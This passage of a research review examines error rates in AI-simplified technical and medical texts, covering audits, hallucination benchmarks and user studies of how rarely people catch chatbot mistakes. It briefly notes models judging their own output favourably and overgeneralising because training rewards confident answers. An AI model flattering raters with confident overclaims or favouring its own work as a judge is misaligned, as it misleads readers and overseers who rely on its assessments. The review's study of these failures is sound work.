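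People who edited the same guidelines by hand, with similar advice, did about as well as GPT-4, reaching a SMOG grade of 11.8. User testing did better. In this method, people try to find and use information in a document, and its writers then fix the passages that caused difficulty. For voriconazole, an antifungal drug, GPT-4 lowered the Flesch-Kincaid grade from 10.5 to 10.3, while user testing lowered it to 7.9. An earlier study found that user-tested guidelines led to 2.5 times as many error-free infusions and injections. Jones and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4's version changed how many mistakes nurses made.

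### How many errors the pharmacists missed

The table of findings also allows an estimate of how well the pharmacists detected errors. There were 55 findings, and 36 of them came from one pharmacist only. Suppose that all 55 were real errors. Three pharmacists then had 55 chances each to catch one, or 165 in total. They took 54 of these chances for omissions, 8 for additions and 20 for changes of meaning:

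(54 + 8 + 20) / (55 × 3) = 82 / 165 ≈ 0.50

On average, each pharmacist caught about half of the errors. The share was 60% for omissions, 38% for additions and 37% for changes of meaning. The pharmacists had both the source and the simplified text in front of them and knew the aims of the study.

The estimate could be too high, because it leaves out any errors that all three missed. If every error were equally easy to spot and the pharmacists worked independently, the overlap between their findings would indicate how many these were. Let p be the chance that one pharmacist catches a given error. At least one of the three catches it with probability 1 − (1 − p)³, and the average number of pharmacists who catch each error that anyone catches is

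3p / (1 − (1 − p)³)

In the study this average was 82 / 55, or 1.49, which gives a p of about 0.38. The guidelines would then have contained about 73 errors, 18 of which all three pharmacists missed. The real number could be larger, since some errors are harder to spot than others and all three pharmacists are likely to miss the hard ones. Counting by subsection also slightly overstates how well the pharmacists did, because two who noticed different omissions in the same subsection are counted as agreeing.

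The estimate could also be too low, because some findings may have been false alarms. The pharmacists had to judge whether each difference mattered clinically, and one may have objected to a rewording that the other two considered harmless. In the extreme case, all 36 findings that only one pharmacist reported were false alarms, and 19 were real errors. The three pharmacists would then have caught those errors 46 times out of a possible 57, a detection rate of 81%.

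The extreme case is unlikely, though, because the pharmacists disagreed about some plain mistakes. The three never all agreed that a meaning had changed, so at least one of them did not mark "hypertension" in place of "hypotension" as a change of meaning, possibly because of the Moses illusion.

Jones and colleagues report high agreement between the pharmacists, with coefficients from 0.87 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. This is compatible with a detection rate of about half, because most subsections had no errors and the pharmacists mostly agreed about those. Jones and colleagues advise guideline authors to check a model's revisions carefully before using them, but by the central estimate, one careful check by one specialist would miss about half of the errors.

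### Medical research rewritten for the public

Additions were the rarest error in the injection guidelines, probably because nurses do not need terms like "hypotension" explained. Texts for lay readers need more explanation, which creates more chances to add something false.

For *FACTPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) had three models write plain language summaries of 115 abstracts from medical trials. Two fifth-year medical students checked the summaries and found at least one false addition in 36 of GPT-4's (31.3%), 44 of Llama-2's (38.3%) and 8 of Alpaca's (7.0%). (The paper's text describes GPT-4's 31.3% as a share of all additions, but the figure matches 36 of 115 summaries.) Some additions presented a research question as a finding. One abstract described a study of whether the drug raloxifene prevents bone weakness in diabetic rats, and Llama-2 wrote that it "can help prevent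 diabetes from causing weak bones". In summarizing another abstract, which compared morphine and steroid injections for arthritic knees, GPT-4 added that if "granny or grandpa" had such pain, a morphine injection could help them better, which the checker considered bad advice.

Alpaca, the weakest of the three models, made the fewest false additions because it hardly simplified anything and mostly copied or deleted text. Its summaries were 0.61 of a school grade harder to read than the abstracts, while GPT-4's were 2.87 grades easier. A low error rate is therefore a good result only if the text has also become simpler.

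A more favourable result comes from PLABA, a competition in which teams submitted software for rewriting medical abstracts sentence by sentence. *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* (Ondov, Xia and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 and 2024 rounds. In 2023, paid expert judges scored the software's versions and four human-written ones, without knowing which came from people. They scored accuracy on three important sentences from each of 40 abstracts, and the organisers converted the scores to a 0–100 scale.

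| | Faithfulness | Completeness | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best system (a version of GPT-3.5) | 96.58 | 98.72 | 91.51 |
| Average of the human versions | 96.26 | 96.16 | 93.56 |

The best system was about as faithful as human writers. Its lead of 0.32 points is too small to mean anything, since halving the score of a single sentence would erase it. An earlier panel of judges had given the same output 94.02 for faithfulness, so the scores depended far more on the choice of judges than on whether software or people wrote the text.

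In the second round, judges scored every sentence of 400 abstracts from 19 submissions, this time with no human versions for comparison. The most accurate submission used BART, an older and much smaller model, and scored 97.72 for accuracy but only 48.81 for simplicity. The best submission overall used GPT-4o and scored 93.07 for accuracy and 92.32 for simplicity, but only 81.18 for completeness, so its text left out a fair amount. Across individual abstracts, Ondov and colleagues found no strong relation between accuracy and simplicity, which suggests that a good system can achieve both.

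A system with high average scores can still make rare but serious errors. The best system of 2023 simplified each abstract one sentence at a time, with the earlier sentences and their simplified versions in its prompt. In one case, after simplifying the second sentence, it continued the pattern and invented the rest of the study, including consistent but fictional numerical results. A patient could hardly have recognised this as an error. Ondov and colleagues did not check every output for such inventions, so nobody knows how common they were.

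Newer models did badly on a stricter test. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers, and prompted the models to use only the trial record and acknowledge missing data. One person scored 51 of the summaries on six measures, from 1 (clear violation) to 3 (full faithfulness). Factual accuracy, meaning correct numbers, averaged 2.29. The lowest average was 1.55, for unsupported claims, so at least 23 of the 51 summaries must have received a 1 on that measure.

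An unsupported claim can still be true, and the score depends entirely on one person's judgment of what counts as a clear violation. Even so, models from 2025 and 2026 kept adding material after being explicitly told not to.

Much of the gap between PLABA and Williams may arise because PLABA's judges scored sentences, while Williams's annotator scored whole summaries, which have more chances to contain an error. Williams also cites an audit of medical summaries in which clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of 12,999 sentences and judged 44% of those hallucinations serious. If hallucinations occurred at random at the 1.47% rate, a 20-sentence text would have about a 26% chance of containing at least one.

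### Misread technical terms

The first study of radiology reports, *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow* (2022), appeared within weeks of ChatGPT's release. A radiologist wrote three fictitious reports, and the researchers asked ChatGPT 15 times to explain each one "to a child using simple language". Fifteen radiologists each judged one version of every report. The radiologist agreed that the text was factually correct in 35 of the 45 cases, and that it contained the information relevant to the patient in 41.

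The researchers also asked the radiologists to highlight incorrect passages, and they did so in 23 of the 45 texts (51%). Yet the radiologists had agreed that all but 10 of the texts were factually correct. At least 13 texts must therefore have been rated correct by a radiologist who also marked a mistake in them, so experts can give a text a favorable overall rating even when they have noticed errors in it.

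Several mistakes came from specialist shorthand. In the report on a brain scan, "DD" stood for differential diagnosis, a condition the doctor is still considering. Some versions presented it as the conclusion, turning a possible brain cancer into a definite one. An enlarged thyroid gland became an infection in one version and an "extra thyroid gland" in another. Other errors made the findings seem less serious and would probably have falsely reassured a patient. A tumour that had almost doubled in size became a "small growth", and one version reported no evidence of cancer spreading although the original described metastases in the lungs.

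Technical terms outside medicine cause the same difficulty. In *Simplifying Peer Review for Accessibility*, Hema Thakur, who trains editors, tested GPT-4 on ten comments of the kind that academic reviewers make about finance papers. Thakur used a general prompt and one written for people with conditions such as dyslexia, and ran each twice on every comment, which produced 40 outputs.

GPT-4 replaced "endogeneity" with "hidden effects". Endogeneity is a statistical problem that arises, for example, when family background influences both people's education and their income, making the effect of education on income look larger than it is. A student who took "hidden effects" literally might look for missing data instead of addressing the real problem. GPT-4 also changed "bounded rationality", which means making decisions with limited time and information, to "limited thinking ability", which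 is wrong and rather insulting in a text for people with cognitive disabilities.

Mentioning their needs in the prompt did not reliably improve the results. Repeating a prompt could also change the content. In Social Science Space's *When Clarity Isn't Enough* (2025), Thakur describes a reviewer's request to analyse subgroups within a dataset, which GPT-4 sometimes turned into a suggestion to add data from "different regions". Two colleagues who simplify the same page of a manual could likewise get different instructions.

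Only Thakur judged the 40 outputs, and the published accounts give examples instead of an error rate. No readers with disabilities took part. The study is useful as a collection of errors in a field with precise terms, but it cannot show how common such errors are.

### Overgeneralisation

A simplified text overgeneralises when it makes a broader claim than its source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the abstracts and articles they came from. They looked for three kinds of broadening:

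- a claim about a particular group becomes a generic, such as "parental warmth is protective";
- a past-tense result becomes a present-tense one;
- a finding becomes a recommendation.

One abstract reported that dulaglutide, at a weekly dose of 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's version described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients and omitted the dose, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

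The table below shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a broad conclusion when the abstract did not. The simple prompt asked only for a summary. The accuracy prompt also told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 61 |
| DeepSeek | 29 | 67 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 26 | not tested |
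| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 22 | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 8 |

With the simple prompt, each of these models narrowed a broad conclusion in at most five of the 100 summaries. Their errors were therefore biased towards broader claims.

Asking for accuracy made most models overgeneralise more. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies might make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of something brings it to mind, but they did not test this. Alternatively, the accuracy prompt may lead a model to write in a more authoritative style, with more flat present-tense statements. Whatever the cause, adding "be accurate" to a request may not help. Lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, reduced overgeneralisation, but chatbot users usually cannot change it.

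Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with ones that experts had written of 100 medical articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The models' summaries were "nearly five times more likely" than the experts' to contain broad conclusions, and Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* repeated that figure. It is an odds ratio of 4.85, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. For example, if 40% of the human summaries had contained a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would put the models at 76%, less than twice the human rate. The human writers were also specialists writing for other specialists, and a university press office might well have overgeneralized more.

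Some of the cases in these counts would not mislead readers. One abstract stated that coffee "did not result in significantly more" of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat, and ChatGPT's version, "does not significantly increase", counts as a broader claim. A broad claim can also be true if other studies support it. When Peters and colleagues later asked models to rate generics, DeepSeek often justified its ratings by citing established knowledge. But a reader who wants to know what one study found cannot tell which parts of the answer came from other sources. Peters told Live Science that generalisation "can seem benign, or even helpful" until one realises that it has changed the meaning.

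The prompts were for summaries, not for simpler language. Summarising permits more omissions than simplifying, so the rates could be lower for a simplification that keeps every sentence. But manuals contain limits of the same kind, such as a filter life that applies only in dry air.

### Errors already in the source

Comparing a simplification with its source cannot reveal errors that the source already contains. Medical abstracts often contain spin, wording that makes a treatment look better than the results justify. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about 60% of abstracts contain spin when a trial's main result is not statistically significant.

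One study used 30 abstracts that put a positive spin on cancer trials without a significant main result, and 30 versions that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove the spin. For example, one original described a treatment as "at least as effective" as its comparator, which the neutral version changed to "not more effective". Twenty-two models rewrote all 60 abstracts in plain language for a reader aged about ten. Three models then rated how beneficial each treatment seemed, from 0 to 10. The simplified versions of abstracts with spin scored 2.47, 3.59 or 4.32 points higher than those of neutral abstracts, depending on which model did the rating.

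No experts judged the simplified texts, which probably inflates the result. In an earlier study, spin raised cancer specialists' ratings of the original abstracts by only 0.71 points, and every model that Yun and colleagues tested was more susceptible. Lay readers' susceptibility might fall between the two or outside that range. The experiment does show that simplifying an abstract does not remove its spin. Some models could recognise spin when asked about it (Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 97% of the abstracts correctly), but they still carried it over when asked only to simplify.

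### Which models and documents the audits cover

Most of the models in these audits are old.

| Study | Source texts | Newest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| *ChatGPT Makes Medicine Easy to Swallow* | Radiology reports | ChatGPT of December 2022 |
| Joseph and colleagues | Abstracts of medical trials | GPT-4 |
| Jones and colleagues | Injection guidelines | GPT-4 |
| Thakur | Reviewers' comments on finance papers | GPT-4 |
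| Ondov and colleagues | Medical abstracts | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Yun and colleagues | Abstracts of cancer trials | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Peters and Chin-Yee | Scientific abstracts and medical articles | ChatGPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek |
| Williams | Clinical trial records | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash |

GPT-4 dates from March 2023 and is several generations behind the leading models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is newer but is also no longer among the strongest. A current model would probably make fewer crude mistakes, such as writing "hypertension" instead of "hypotension" or mistaking "DD" for a diagnosis.

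Newer models do not clearly overgeneralise less. Of the 100 medical abstracts Peters and Chin-Yee used, 20 contained a broad conclusion. With the simple prompt, so did 34 of the summaries by GPT-3.5, 50 by GPT-4 Turbo, 65 by ChatGPT-4o and 41 by ChatGPT-4.5. The figures for Claude were 19 with Claude 2, 31 with 3.5 Sonnet and 40 with 3.7 Sonnet, although the differences between Claude's summaries and the abstracts were not statistically significant. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that models overgeneralise because they are trained on human ratings, and raters may prefer confident answers to hedged ones. If they are right, greater ability alone will not solve the problem, and any improvement depends on whether developers have since changed what they reward.

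None of these audits covers maintenance manuals, device instructions, chemical safety sheets, hospital discharge instructions, or texts in Simplified Technical English. Most cover medical research, which differs from manuals in ways that could raise or lower the error rate. A manual's steps are often short already, so a model has less to cut, but manuals also contain many of the rare, product-specific details that models seem most likely to explain wrongly. The injection guidelines contain steps and quantities, as manuals do, but they concern well-known drugs and their readers are trained staff. Someone simplifying the manual of an unfamiliar machine has neither a well-known subject nor that training.

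## Measured error rates in AI explanations

The hallucination rates that companies quote come from benchmarks, the standard tests that evaluators run on each new model. Benchmarks are larger and more current than the audits of medical texts, but most of them test summaries or short factual answers. A model with a 5% hallucination rate will therefore not necessarily make errors in 5% of the manuals it simplifies. The rate may not even mean that 5% of its answers contain an error.

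### How a hallucination rate is produced

An evaluator chooses a set of questions or documents, collects the model's answers, and usually splits each answer into claims, which are statements small enough to be entirely true or entirely false. The evaluator then checks each claim against a source text or a reference such as the web.

Suppose a chatbot gives this answer about a compressed-air filter: "The filter removes water and oil. Its bowl is plastic. Change the filter every two years." The answer makes four claims. If the manual supports the first three but gives a one-year replacement interval, the error rate is 25% by claim and 100% by answer. If the manual also doesn't specify the bowl's material, a faithfulness test counts that claim as a second hallucination, even if the bowl is plastic.

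Longer answers are more likely to contain an error, so the gap between the percentage of claims that are wrong and the percentage of answers that contain an error grows with length. If 2% of claims are wrong and errors are independent, about 10% of five-claim answers contain an error, compared with 33% of 20-claim answers (1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.33) and 64% of 50-claim answers.

Errors are rarely independent. A model that mistakes one pump for another may get every claim about it wrong. With 20 claims per answer and a 2% error rate per claim, the share of answers containing an error could range from 2%, if every answer were either entirely right or entirely wrong, to 40%, if no answer had more than one error. Readers therefore learn little about the error rate per answer unless the evaluator publishes it alongside the rate per claim.

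OpenAI measured GPT-5.2's errors both by claim and by answer, using prompts that resemble real ChatGPT conversations. Aigazine, a technology news site, reports that 0.8% of the model's claims were wrong and 5.8% of its answers contained at least one major error, compared with 1.5% and 8.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.1. That is a 47% reduction by claim and a 34% reduction by answer, the more important measure when the answer explains a procedure.

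### Tests in which the model has a document

Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations, ranks models by how faithfully they summarise. It gives each model more than 7,700 articles and asks for summaries that use only the information in the article, draw no inferences and are at most 20% of the article's length. Vectara's own detection software scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5. The rate excludes articles that the model declined to summarise, so Vectara also publishes how often each model answered.

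About half of the articles are difficult texts. Vectara's example of one comes from a processor's reference manual and explains which pins set the order in which the chip tries different ways of starting up. Models hallucinated more often on difficult articles than on easy ones, and more often on long articles than on short ones. Vectara reports results by subject and difficulty but not for manuals alone.

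When Vectara introduced this set of articles in November 2025, the lowest rate was 3.3%, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small, cheap model. Gemini 3 Pro, then Google's newest and most capable model, had a rate of 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also exceeded 10%. More capable models may add more inferences, which break Vectara's rules even when correct, but the published rates count true and false additions together.

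*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of four tests from Google. FACTS Grounding, the test most relevant to simplification, gives the model a document of up to 32,000 tokens (very roughly 24,000 words) and a user's request, such as to rewrite the document, summarise it or answer questions about it. The model must rely on the document alone. Two other language models, called judges, then check the response, which fails if it contains even one unsupported claim or is too vague to answer the request. The score is the share of responses that pass, averaged over the two judges. Google DeepMind (2025) published some of the questions in the four tests and kept the rest private, which makes it harder for developers to train their models on the answers.

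Because this standard is strict, the failure rates are high. FACTS Grounding failed 25.8% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses and 54.4% of GPT-4.1's. The *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) reports much lower rates for the same models, 6.65% and 11.94%, on FaithJudge, a test in which the judge first sees examples of hallucinations that people have marked. Both tests rank Gemini above GPT-4.1, but depending on the test, a reader could conclude that GPT-4.1 departs from a document in about one response out of eight or in more than half.

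The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared several with human ratings of 320 responses. Their published precision and recall imply that people had rated 252 of the responses as grounded, meaning fully supported, and 68 as ungrounded. The table shows how the judges from the first version of the test and the current version did:

| Judge | Version of the test | Ungrounded responses caught, out of 68 | Grounded responses wrongly failed, out of 252 |
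|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | First | 10 (15%) | 3 (1%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | First | 19 (28%) | 54 (21%) |
| GPT-4o | First | 20 (29%) | 29 (12%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Current | 33 (49%) | 42 (17%) |
| GPT-5 | Current | 46 (68%) | 69 (27%) |

The current judges are much better at catching ungrounded responses, which is a good reason not to compare scores from the two versions. They also fail more than a fifth of good responses on average. If that rate held for every model, a model that never departed from its document would score only about 78%. GPT-5.2 led FACTS Grounding in March 2026 with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), so the best models may already be close to the highest score possible with these judges.

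That estimate is shaky. On the same assumptions, a model whose every response was ungrounded would score about 42%, because the judges miss so many errors, but OpenAI's o3 scored only 36.2%. Either the judges' error rates differ between models or many of o3's responses failed for being vague. Some of the "wrongly failed" responses may also contain real errors that the human raters overlooked, as the pharmacists overlooked errors in the injection guidelines. Models also tend to favour their own output. Cheng and colleagues used two judges to reduce this bias, but those judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, came second and third of the 15 models listed on the test they helped to judge.

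Such tests measure false explanations poorly because they forbid explanations that go beyond the document. The torque wrench detail in the invented filter procedure would fail FACTS Grounding, although it is correct and useful. Cheng and colleagues also avoided requests that require expert knowledge, which is often needed to explain a technical manual well.

### Tests in which the model answers from memory

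Several benchmarks use short questions to test the knowledge a model draws on when it explains a term. In SimpleQA, which OpenAI released in 2024, a judge grades each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Cheng and colleagues adapted the method for FACTS Parametric, whose 2,104 questions include one about the boiling point of the chemical triphosgene. In March 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best score, 78.93%.

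Ranking models by their share of correct answers rewards guessing. On FACTS Parametric, o3 answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5 (57.0% versus 55.7%), but it also answered more incorrectly (about 41% versus 31%), because it declined to answer only 1.9% of the questions, while GPT-5 declined 13.3%.

More recent results come from *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. It covers subjects such as engineering, health, law and software. Its net score adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for wrong ones and ignores questions that the model declines, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend. In late 2026 Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54 on a scale from −100 to 100, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, 68%.

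The difference between the last two figures for Fable 5.1 implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. The published figures for Gemini 4 Carbon imply that it answered about 59% correctly and 5% wrongly, and did not fully answer the rest. Gemini therefore gave fewer correct answers, either because it lacked the information or because it declined to answer more often, but it also gave far fewer wrong ones. That is probably better for explaining an unfamiliar manual, because a user can look up a missing explanation but may never discover that one is false.

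Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which does not mean what most people would expect. It is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not answer correctly:

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

*AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, uses the hallucination rate to measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon had 11%. Fable 5.1's rate works out at about 69%, although it was wrong on only about 24% of the questions it attempted and 22% of all questions. The hallucination rate is higher because it excludes questions the model answered correctly. A model that got 90 questions out of 100 right and guessed wrongly on the other ten would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

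A model could make more or fewer errors when explaining a manual than it does on FACTS Parametric. The benchmark is unusually difficult, because Cheng and colleagues kept only questions that five other models had all failed. But every answer is in Wikipedia, which does not explain the purpose of a washer in a little-known pump. A short answer also contains only one fact, whereas an explanation has to connect facts. A model could correctly state what a drain valve is and what a pressure gauge shows, and still give the wrong reason for waiting until the gauge reads zero.

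The survey *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) notes that benchmarks often focus on a single task, such as answering questions or summarising. To simplify a manual, a model has to both follow the document and draw on its memory to explain it. A model could do well on separate tests of these tasks and still combine them badly, for example by replacing a rule in the manual with one that is true of most other machines.

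### Whether omissions count

Most hallucination rates do not count omissions. Vectara's length limit forces a model to leave out at least four-fifths of the text, and its software checks only what the summary includes. A model could therefore get a perfect score by writing one true sentence about each article. SourcePulse's *hallucination-leaderboard by vectara* notes that the ranking does not assess the overall quality of summaries.

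FACTS Grounding would reject some answers that omit information, but only those that fail to answer the request at all. One of its examples of an unacceptable response is a summary of wind energy's advantages and disadvantages that says only that it is clean and "has some challenges too". A version of the filter procedure without the instruction to wait for 0 bar would probably pass, because it would give a specific answer and contain only supported claims.

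FACTS Multimodal, which tests models on questions about pictures, counts omissions as well as false statements. For each question, people listed relevant facts and marked the essential ones. A response has to cover the essential facts and contradict nothing on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to cover the essential facts in 32.3% of its responses and contradicted something on the list in 41.2%. GPT-5 failed on coverage more often (40.1%) but contradicted the list less often (35.3%). When Cheng and colleagues compared the automated judge with human raters, a response needed only about half of the essential facts to pass. By that standard, an explanation of a maintenance procedure could omit several steps and still pass.

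Harvey LAB-AA, Artificial Analysis's benchmark of legal work, is stricter. Judges check each piece of work against a list of criteria and the source documents, and work with a serious hallucination gets no credit even if it meets every criterion. Researchers could test simplified manuals in a similar way, but someone who knows the machine would first have to list the warnings, quantities and conditions that each simplified version must keep.

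### Feedback on a statistics exam

The benchmarks contain few explanations of the kind a teacher gives. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined 2,389 such explanations. In January 2024, 70 students at the University of Munich took a mock exam in introductory statistics on an online platform. The platform sent each answer to GPT-4 with the exercise, the correct solution and the marking guidelines, and GPT-4 explained what was right or wrong about the answer. A researcher who also marks the real exam read all the feedback and flagged anything that could mislead or confuse a beginner. Another researcher checked the flagged passages.

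Of GPT-4's pieces of feedback, 167 (6.99%) contained errors. On average, each student received more than two pieces with an error. GPT-4 made these errors even though it had the correct solutions, much as a model has the source text when it simplifies a manual.

About 11% of GPT-4's feedback on students' incorrect answers contained errors, compared with under 3% of its feedback on correct ones. This is probably because GPT-4 could confirm a correct answer in a sentence or two but had to explain more when the answer was wrong. Students who answered incorrectly received most of the errors and were also the least likely to recognize them.

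Two exercises accounted for 64 of the 167 errors. In one, students had to read values from a new table, but GPT-4 used an earlier table instead. In the other, a variable recorded whether a household had any children (1 for yes and 0 for no), but GPT-4 explained it as the number of children. Errors like these would matter in a manual with several similar tables or a switch whose settings are 0 and 1. An average error rate can also mislead, because GPT-4 made no errors on 13 of the 38 exercises but gave wrong feedback to almost half of the students on the exercise with the two tables.

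Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily spot from convincing but wrong explanations. In one easily spotted error, GPT-4 rejected "0.3021 euros" as an answer because the solution said "30 cents". Most students would notice that their answer was right, although an insecure student might not. GPT-4 also sometimes used an English word in the German text, and once brought birds and fish into an exercise about cats and dogs. The convincing errors include confusing ordinal data, which have an order (such as school grades), with nominal data, which have none (such as eye colour). In 14 other cases, GPT-4 showed one valid formula for a statistic but described the steps of a different one. A student who tried to follow both would probably be confused but might not realise that the feedback was at fault.

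This distinction rests on the researchers' judgment. They did not ask students to find the errors, and they give no totals for the two kinds. In an end-of-course survey, 93% of the students who had taken the mock exam rated the feedback as useful, and students rarely used the feature for asking further questions about it. The errors therefore seem not to have bothered students much, but students may have missed them, or noticed them and still found the rest of the feedback helpful.

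The true error rate could be higher than 7%, because the second researcher checked only what the first had flagged, so any errors the first missed were not counted. It could also be lower, because the researchers counted minor faults such as mistranslated words, and they describe many of the wrong explanations as incomplete for the purposes of the course rather than plainly false.

Results from programming courses are less consistent. In studies that Herklotz and colleagues review, mostly from 2023 and 2024, models often missed the mistake in a student's program, and some reported mistakes that did not exist. In other studies, experts rated a model's feedback as more correct and easier to understand than a human's. For product support, Artificial Analysis lists τ²-Bench Telecom, a benchmark in which a model and a user must work together to solve a technical problem. A test like this can show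 whether the problem gets solved, but a model can solve it while giving the user a false explanation of the cause.

### Whether newer models make fewer errors

Models have become much better at answering questions from memory. When AA-Omniscience appeared in November 2025, only four of 40 models had a net score above zero, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 13. About a year later, Gemini 4 Carbon scored 54, even though Artificial Analysis had since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

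Progress with documents has been less steady. OpenAI's models scored as follows on FACTS Grounding:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 36.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.17% |

In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.1 also made major errors more often than GPT-5, in 8.8% of its answers compared with 7.3%. Among Google's models, Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on FACTS Grounding, below the 74.2% of its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It still ranked first on FACTS overall, because the overall score averages all four tests and Gemini 3 Pro did much better on the other text-based ones. Someone using the overall score to choose a model for simplifying manuals would have picked the one less faithful to documents.

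Developers' reports from 2026 show the same unevenness. Anthropic says hallucination is "markedly improved" in Claude Sonnet 5 compared with Sonnet 4.6. But its Mythos 5.1 declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 did, so it gives more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Anthropic puts Mythos 5.1's net score slightly below Mythos 5's.

### Whether the remaining errors are harder to notice

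As models make fewer errors, the remaining ones may also be harder to notice. This is only a hypothesis, because none of these benchmarks measures whether readers detect the errors. It is plausible because developers can most easily remove the errors that their tests and raters catch. In the comparison with human ratings, even GPT-5 missed about a third of the ungrounded responses. If developers train models with judges like these, the errors that survive will tend to be the ones the judges miss, and human readers may well miss many of them too. In the Munich exam, a better model would presumably stop rejecting "0.3021 euros" before it stopped giving subtly wrong explanations of ordinal data.

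There are also reasons to doubt the hypothesis. Some recent models decline to answer when they lack the information, which should remove many convincing guesses about obscure details. Better models may also still make occasional mistakes that anyone can spot.

Even if the hypothesis is true, readers may not miss more errors than before. They would miss more only if the new model made new subtle errors, or if they checked less carefully because they rarely found anything wrong. If readers caught 60% of the old model's errors and the new model makes half as many, they would miss more only if they caught fewer than 20% of the new model's errors.

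For a fairly simple direct test, researchers could have an older and a newer model explain the same documents, ask experts to list the errors in each explanation, and measure what share of those errors ordinary readers find. Herklotz and colleagues suggest something similar for future courses, in which students would review each piece of feedback and flag possible errors.

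## Experiments in which people meet wrong AI explanations

Audits and benchmarks count the errors in a model's output, but to find out how many of them people notice, researchers have to show people wrong explanations and record what they do. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI advice and distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it against another source and relying on it. People can doubt an answer and still rely on it, or reject it without finding the error. The review classifies all 18 studies as examining reliance, but only six as examining checking and two as examining doubt. When a study measures only reliance, a fall could mean that people found the errors or that they became suspicious of correct answers too.

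### Statistics learners with a faulty chatbot

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, studied a situation close to that of someone using AI to understand difficult material. They built a chatbot for learning introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors about the topics people were studying. The 177 participants, who were college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could ask the chatbot for help or consult an online textbook or a search engine. Every chatbot answer had a button below it for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for reports.

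Learners had only about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an announcement from Tiffany Li's university. The errors also reduced the share of practice problems learners solved by at least half. Those who met errors solved 25 to 30%, while a group whose chatbot made no errors solved 60 to 66% of the same problems.

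Noticing an error is not the same as reporting it. Some learners may have had doubts but moved on without pressing the button, so the true detection rate could be above 15%. The practice scores give a rough idea of how far above. Let n be the share of cases in which a learner noticed the error, a the accuracy in those cases, and b the accuracy in the rest. Overall accuracy is then

n × a + (1 − n) × b

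Suppose that learners who noticed an error did as well as the group without errors, so that a was about 63%. Overall accuracy with errors was about 27.5%. If learners who missed an error always got the problem wrong (b = 0), the detection rate n would be 0.275 / 0.63, or about 44%. If n was only 15%, learners who missed an error must still have solved about 21% of the problems. On these assumptions, the detection rate was between 15% and 44%. It could have been higher if learners often realised that the chatbot was wrong but could not work out the right answer.

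The low reporting rate is more striking because the bonus gave learners a reason to report anything that looked odd. Someone using a chatbot at home has no bonus, and no button under each answer as a reminder that it may be wrong. But a person about to repair an expensive machine has more at stake than a study participant.

Li and colleagues describe the setting as quasi-experimental, a term for studies that do not assign people to conditions purely at random. They estimated the effects with Bayesian causal inference, which can adjust only for differences that researchers have measured. Unmeasured differences between the groups are unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points or more, but could more easily explain smaller gaps between kinds of learner.

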